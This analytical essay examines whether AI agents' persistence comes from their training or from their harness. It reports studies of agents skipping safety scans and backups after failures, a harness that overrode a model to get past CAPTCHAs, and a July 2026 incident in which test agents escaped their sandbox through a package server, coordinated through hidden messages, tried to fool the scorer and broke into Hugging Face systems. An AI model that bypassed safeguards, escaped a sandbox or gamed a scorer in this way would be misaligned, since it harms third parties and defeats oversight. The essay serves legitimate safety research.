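To show that training in a harness taught a model to retry, a researcher could train two copies of the same model on the same tasks for the same number of steps. One copy would train in a bare loop, and the other in a harness that sends "try again" whenever the model stops after a failure. The researcher would then run both copies and the untrained original in the bare loop, starting from the same saved failures.

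The experiment measures how often the model retries without being prompted after it sees an error. Suppose, hypothetically, that the original model retries after 20% of errors, the copy trained in the bare loop after 45%, and the copy trained in the "try again" harness after 60%. Training on the tasks would account for 25 percentage points and the "try again" message for another 15. If the "try again" copy retried after only 30%, the harness would have made it dependent on being told to retry. A third copy, trained in a harness that retries silently, would test the prediction that silent retries weaken the model's habit of retrying.

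The test should also vary the error message, as in the bare-loop experiment, because a copy that retries even when a retry is pointless has learned only to retry by reflex. Kim and colleagues' results are a reason to repeat the test with renamed tools. Each training arm also needs several runs, since two copies trained the same way can still differ.

No published study appears to have run this test on retries. The multi-harness study has the closest design, but it tests whether gains from training persist. Software such as Polar makes the experiment practical because it can train models through almost any harness without rewriting the harness.

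### Memory and self-improvement in a minimal loop

Behaviour can also move out of the program without training, if a prompt explains what to do. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness as a Language*, built a framework called JAZ whose central loop does little more than let the model write and run Python code. The code can start copies of the agent, called subagents, and refer to the agent's prompt and history as variables. Li, Liu and colleagues asked whether prompts in this loop could replace harnesses built for memory and self-improvement.

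One test was StuLife, which simulates a student's semester as a sequence of 1,284 tasks. Of the scored tasks, 207 depend on something the agent learned more than 50 tasks earlier. GPT-5.4 nano passed 70% of these in JAZ and 62% in Letta, a harness designed for long-term memory. On AppWorld, agents revised their own prompts and tools after feedback from tests. JAZ scored 74%, and ACE, a harness designed for self-improvement, scored 70%.

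These behaviours therefore didn't require a specialised harness, and finding one in an agent is poor evidence that the model needs it. But the model still had prompting, because when its input was nearly full, JAZ inserted a message telling it to hand the remaining work to a subagent. The developers supplied a code template for doing this, and the model decided what to pass on.

The loop also mattered, since a version with subagents but without the history as a variable passed only 32% of the same StuLife tasks. *Harness as a Language* does not show that the model would have kept working through the semester on its own, because a check sent the agent back to work if it stopped before attempting every task.

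A developer can make an agent retry through code, a prompt or training, and the logs may look alike in all three cases. If someone moves the model to another harness, it keeps the trained habit, but the code and prompt are lost unless the new developer copies them.

### The deployed agent and the model inside it

Some people would say that none of this matters to users, who never meet a bare model. If an agent gets past a CAPTCHA that a website put there on purpose, the website's owner has the same complaint whether the idea to continue came from the weights or from a message. *CoHARL* (2026) expresses this view in its training objective. It treats the agent as a coupled pair of weights and harness, and looks for the pair with the highest expected reward,

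$$\max_{\theta,h} J(\theta,h).$$

For a company deciding whether to release a product, the relevant persistence rate is likewise $r(\theta,h^*)$, where $h^*$ is the harness it will ship. Working out how much of that rate is due to the model and how much to the harness would not make the product safer. The same rate is relevant to a customer deciding whether to give the agent a password.

That rate stops being informative when the harness changes, which happens often because customers run models in their own harnesses and vendors revise their system prompts. Predicting behaviour in a new harness requires $r(\theta,h)$ across many harnesses. If a model finds a way around a block in 30% of runs in every harness tested, it will probably do so at a similar rate in the next one. If it does so in 70% of runs in one harness and almost none in the others, that pairing of model and harness is the likely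 cause.

Claims about a model's goals need this second kind of evidence and more. A habit acquired in a training harness still belongs to the model, since all its other dispositions also come from training. But a habit of repeating failed calls isn't much evidence of a goal. A model that aimed to get the file would stop calling a dead server and look elsewhere without being prompted to.

Deciding who should fix a fault requires both kinds of measurement, because the part that caused the behaviour isn't always the best place to prevent it. In the CAPTCHA case, GPT-6 Astra asked for a person under three harnesses, and one harness overrode it. That harness's developers can fix the problem by changing a message. If a model bypassed CAPTCHAs in every harness, its developer would need to fix the model, and customers would want a way to block the behaviour in the meantime.

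### A failed scanner and an unscanned upload

*The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a case where the model causes the fault and the harness can prevent it. Suppose an agent has to scan a report for sensitive information, check that it has permission, and upload the file. If the scanner is down, a resourceful agent may find a way to upload the file without the scan, which counts as successful replanning by the usual measure but removes a safeguard.

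Ma and colleagues tested seven models on 12 kinds of task involving file changes, uploads and database queries. Each task required a protective step, such as making a backup before editing. In some runs the researchers made the protective service fail, and in others they introduced random faults. Agents dropped the protection after a failure in 41 of 249 runs with targeted faults and 9 of 247 with random faults, though agents also encountered the two kinds of fault at different rates. In 39 of those 50 runs, the agent still completed the task. A benchmark that scored only the result would have counted those 39 runs as good recoveries.

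Agents also lost protection in 84 of 251 runs without a fault, so recovery was not the only problem. GPT-4.1 mini never dropped a safeguard after a failure, but it skipped the safeguard from the start in 25 of its 36 runs with targeted faults. DeepSeek Flash kept the protection in all 36 of its runs. Because the tools and tasks were the same, these differences probably come from the models.

A second experiment covered 1,296 runs with four models. In all 314 losses that followed a failure, the model had seen the failure message and written a new response before the loss. Better information did not reliably help, since in 68 runs the agent went ahead even though a verification tool had correctly reported that the protection was missing.

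The harness could still stop the loss. In a third experiment, Ma and colleagues placed a check in the program that carries out sensitive operations, so that an upload without a valid scan could not take effect whichever tool the model chose. All 97 losses occurred in runs without this check and none in the 576 scheduled runs with it, as expected from a correctly built check. But when services failed and the harness only blocked the operation, GPT-4o mini completed just 9 of 35 tasks. When the harness also explained what was missing and how to recover, the model completed 21 of 33. Every arm had the same recovery tools, so the safe route was always available, but the model often needed guidance to find it.

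For a customer running such an agent, the check is the better first fix because it doesn't depend on which model the agent uses. A developer choosing a model still has reason to prefer DeepSeek Flash for its record. Most of the models were older than today's flagships, so the rates may have changed.

### The Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is a harder case because the persistence was extreme and the harness was unusual. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether agents can exploit a specified software vulnerability. The agents' sandboxes had no direct internet access but could reach an internal server for software packages. Some agents exploited that server to reach the internet, and between 11 and 13 July agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. According to OpenAI's technical report,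 an internal research model carried out much of the activity and GPT-5.6 Sol a smaller part.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the package server as a message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked so they could fool it.

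According to METR, the instructions made clear that the agent should use only the intended vulnerability and would fail if it used another approach. METR's account of the instructions and OpenAI's discussion of persistence don't mention retry code, continuation messages or a prompt line telling agents to keep going, though the harness may still have had some of them. METR's account also doesn't mention an accepted way to report that a task was impossible, an option that sharply reduced GPT-5's cheating in ImpossibleBench.

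Other parts of the set-up did encourage long searches. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also gave agents a range of reasoning budgets, some far larger than its products allow, and agents with larger budgets used the board more often. Many agents ran for days, and OpenAI reports that its models "rarely 'gave up'" on any task. The same models would have had far fewer chances to keep trying in a harness that ended runs after an hour.

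The agent that started the main board discovered that it could create folders on the package server. Seven hours later, having concluded that its task was impossible and noticed other agents using the same server, it left them a request for help in a folder name. METR describes no harness message that prompted this step. Later agents are harder to label because they joined after reading requests and assignments from other agents. Nine of 30 randomly chosen runs had received work that traced back to one coordinating agent. Another agent, usually a copy of the same model, prompted these later agents to join, but the labels cover only unprompted steps and steps prompted by the harness.

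Training partly explains this behavior. OpenAI found that probing of off-limits infrastructure increased during one of the training runs behind the research model, especially when the expected tools or internet access failed. In one training task, an agent had to set the time shown on a social media post, but the interface had no way to do this. The agent discovered that its browser had administrator rights, used them to take control of the machine, changed the time, and received a reward. That reward trained the model to take a forbidden route when the harness lacked a working tool.

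The habit may also have carried over. OpenAI replaced the compromised package server on 6 July, wiping the first message board. Two days later, agents built on the research model, which had trained while that board existed, found a new way to leave messages on the replacement server. This would be expected if training had taught the behaviour, but OpenAI reports no comparison with a copy of the model trained without such a channel. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

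Judging the system that ran in July means considering the model together with its sandbox, impossible tasks and long budgets. OpenAI is repairing that system with tighter network isolation and automated monitoring of the models' reasoning. It estimates that the monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The 100-fold reduction under OpenAI's production harness and system prompt is also a result about whole systems. OpenAI compared that setup with simpler research prompts, so much of the reduction may come from the system prompt's wording, which encourages agents to stay within bounds.

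The July record should concern anyone who might run the model outside the production harness, even if that harness works well, because the reduction depends on a prompt and harness they may not have. OpenAI's plan therefore also includes changes to training, such as penalising unsafe behaviour and exploitation of faulty tools during reinforcement learning.

Separating the two sources would require running the research model in both harnesses, with each prompt, on possible and impossible tasks. METR could not do this, because OpenAI had deactivated the model and restricted access to it after the incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators of future incidents to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.
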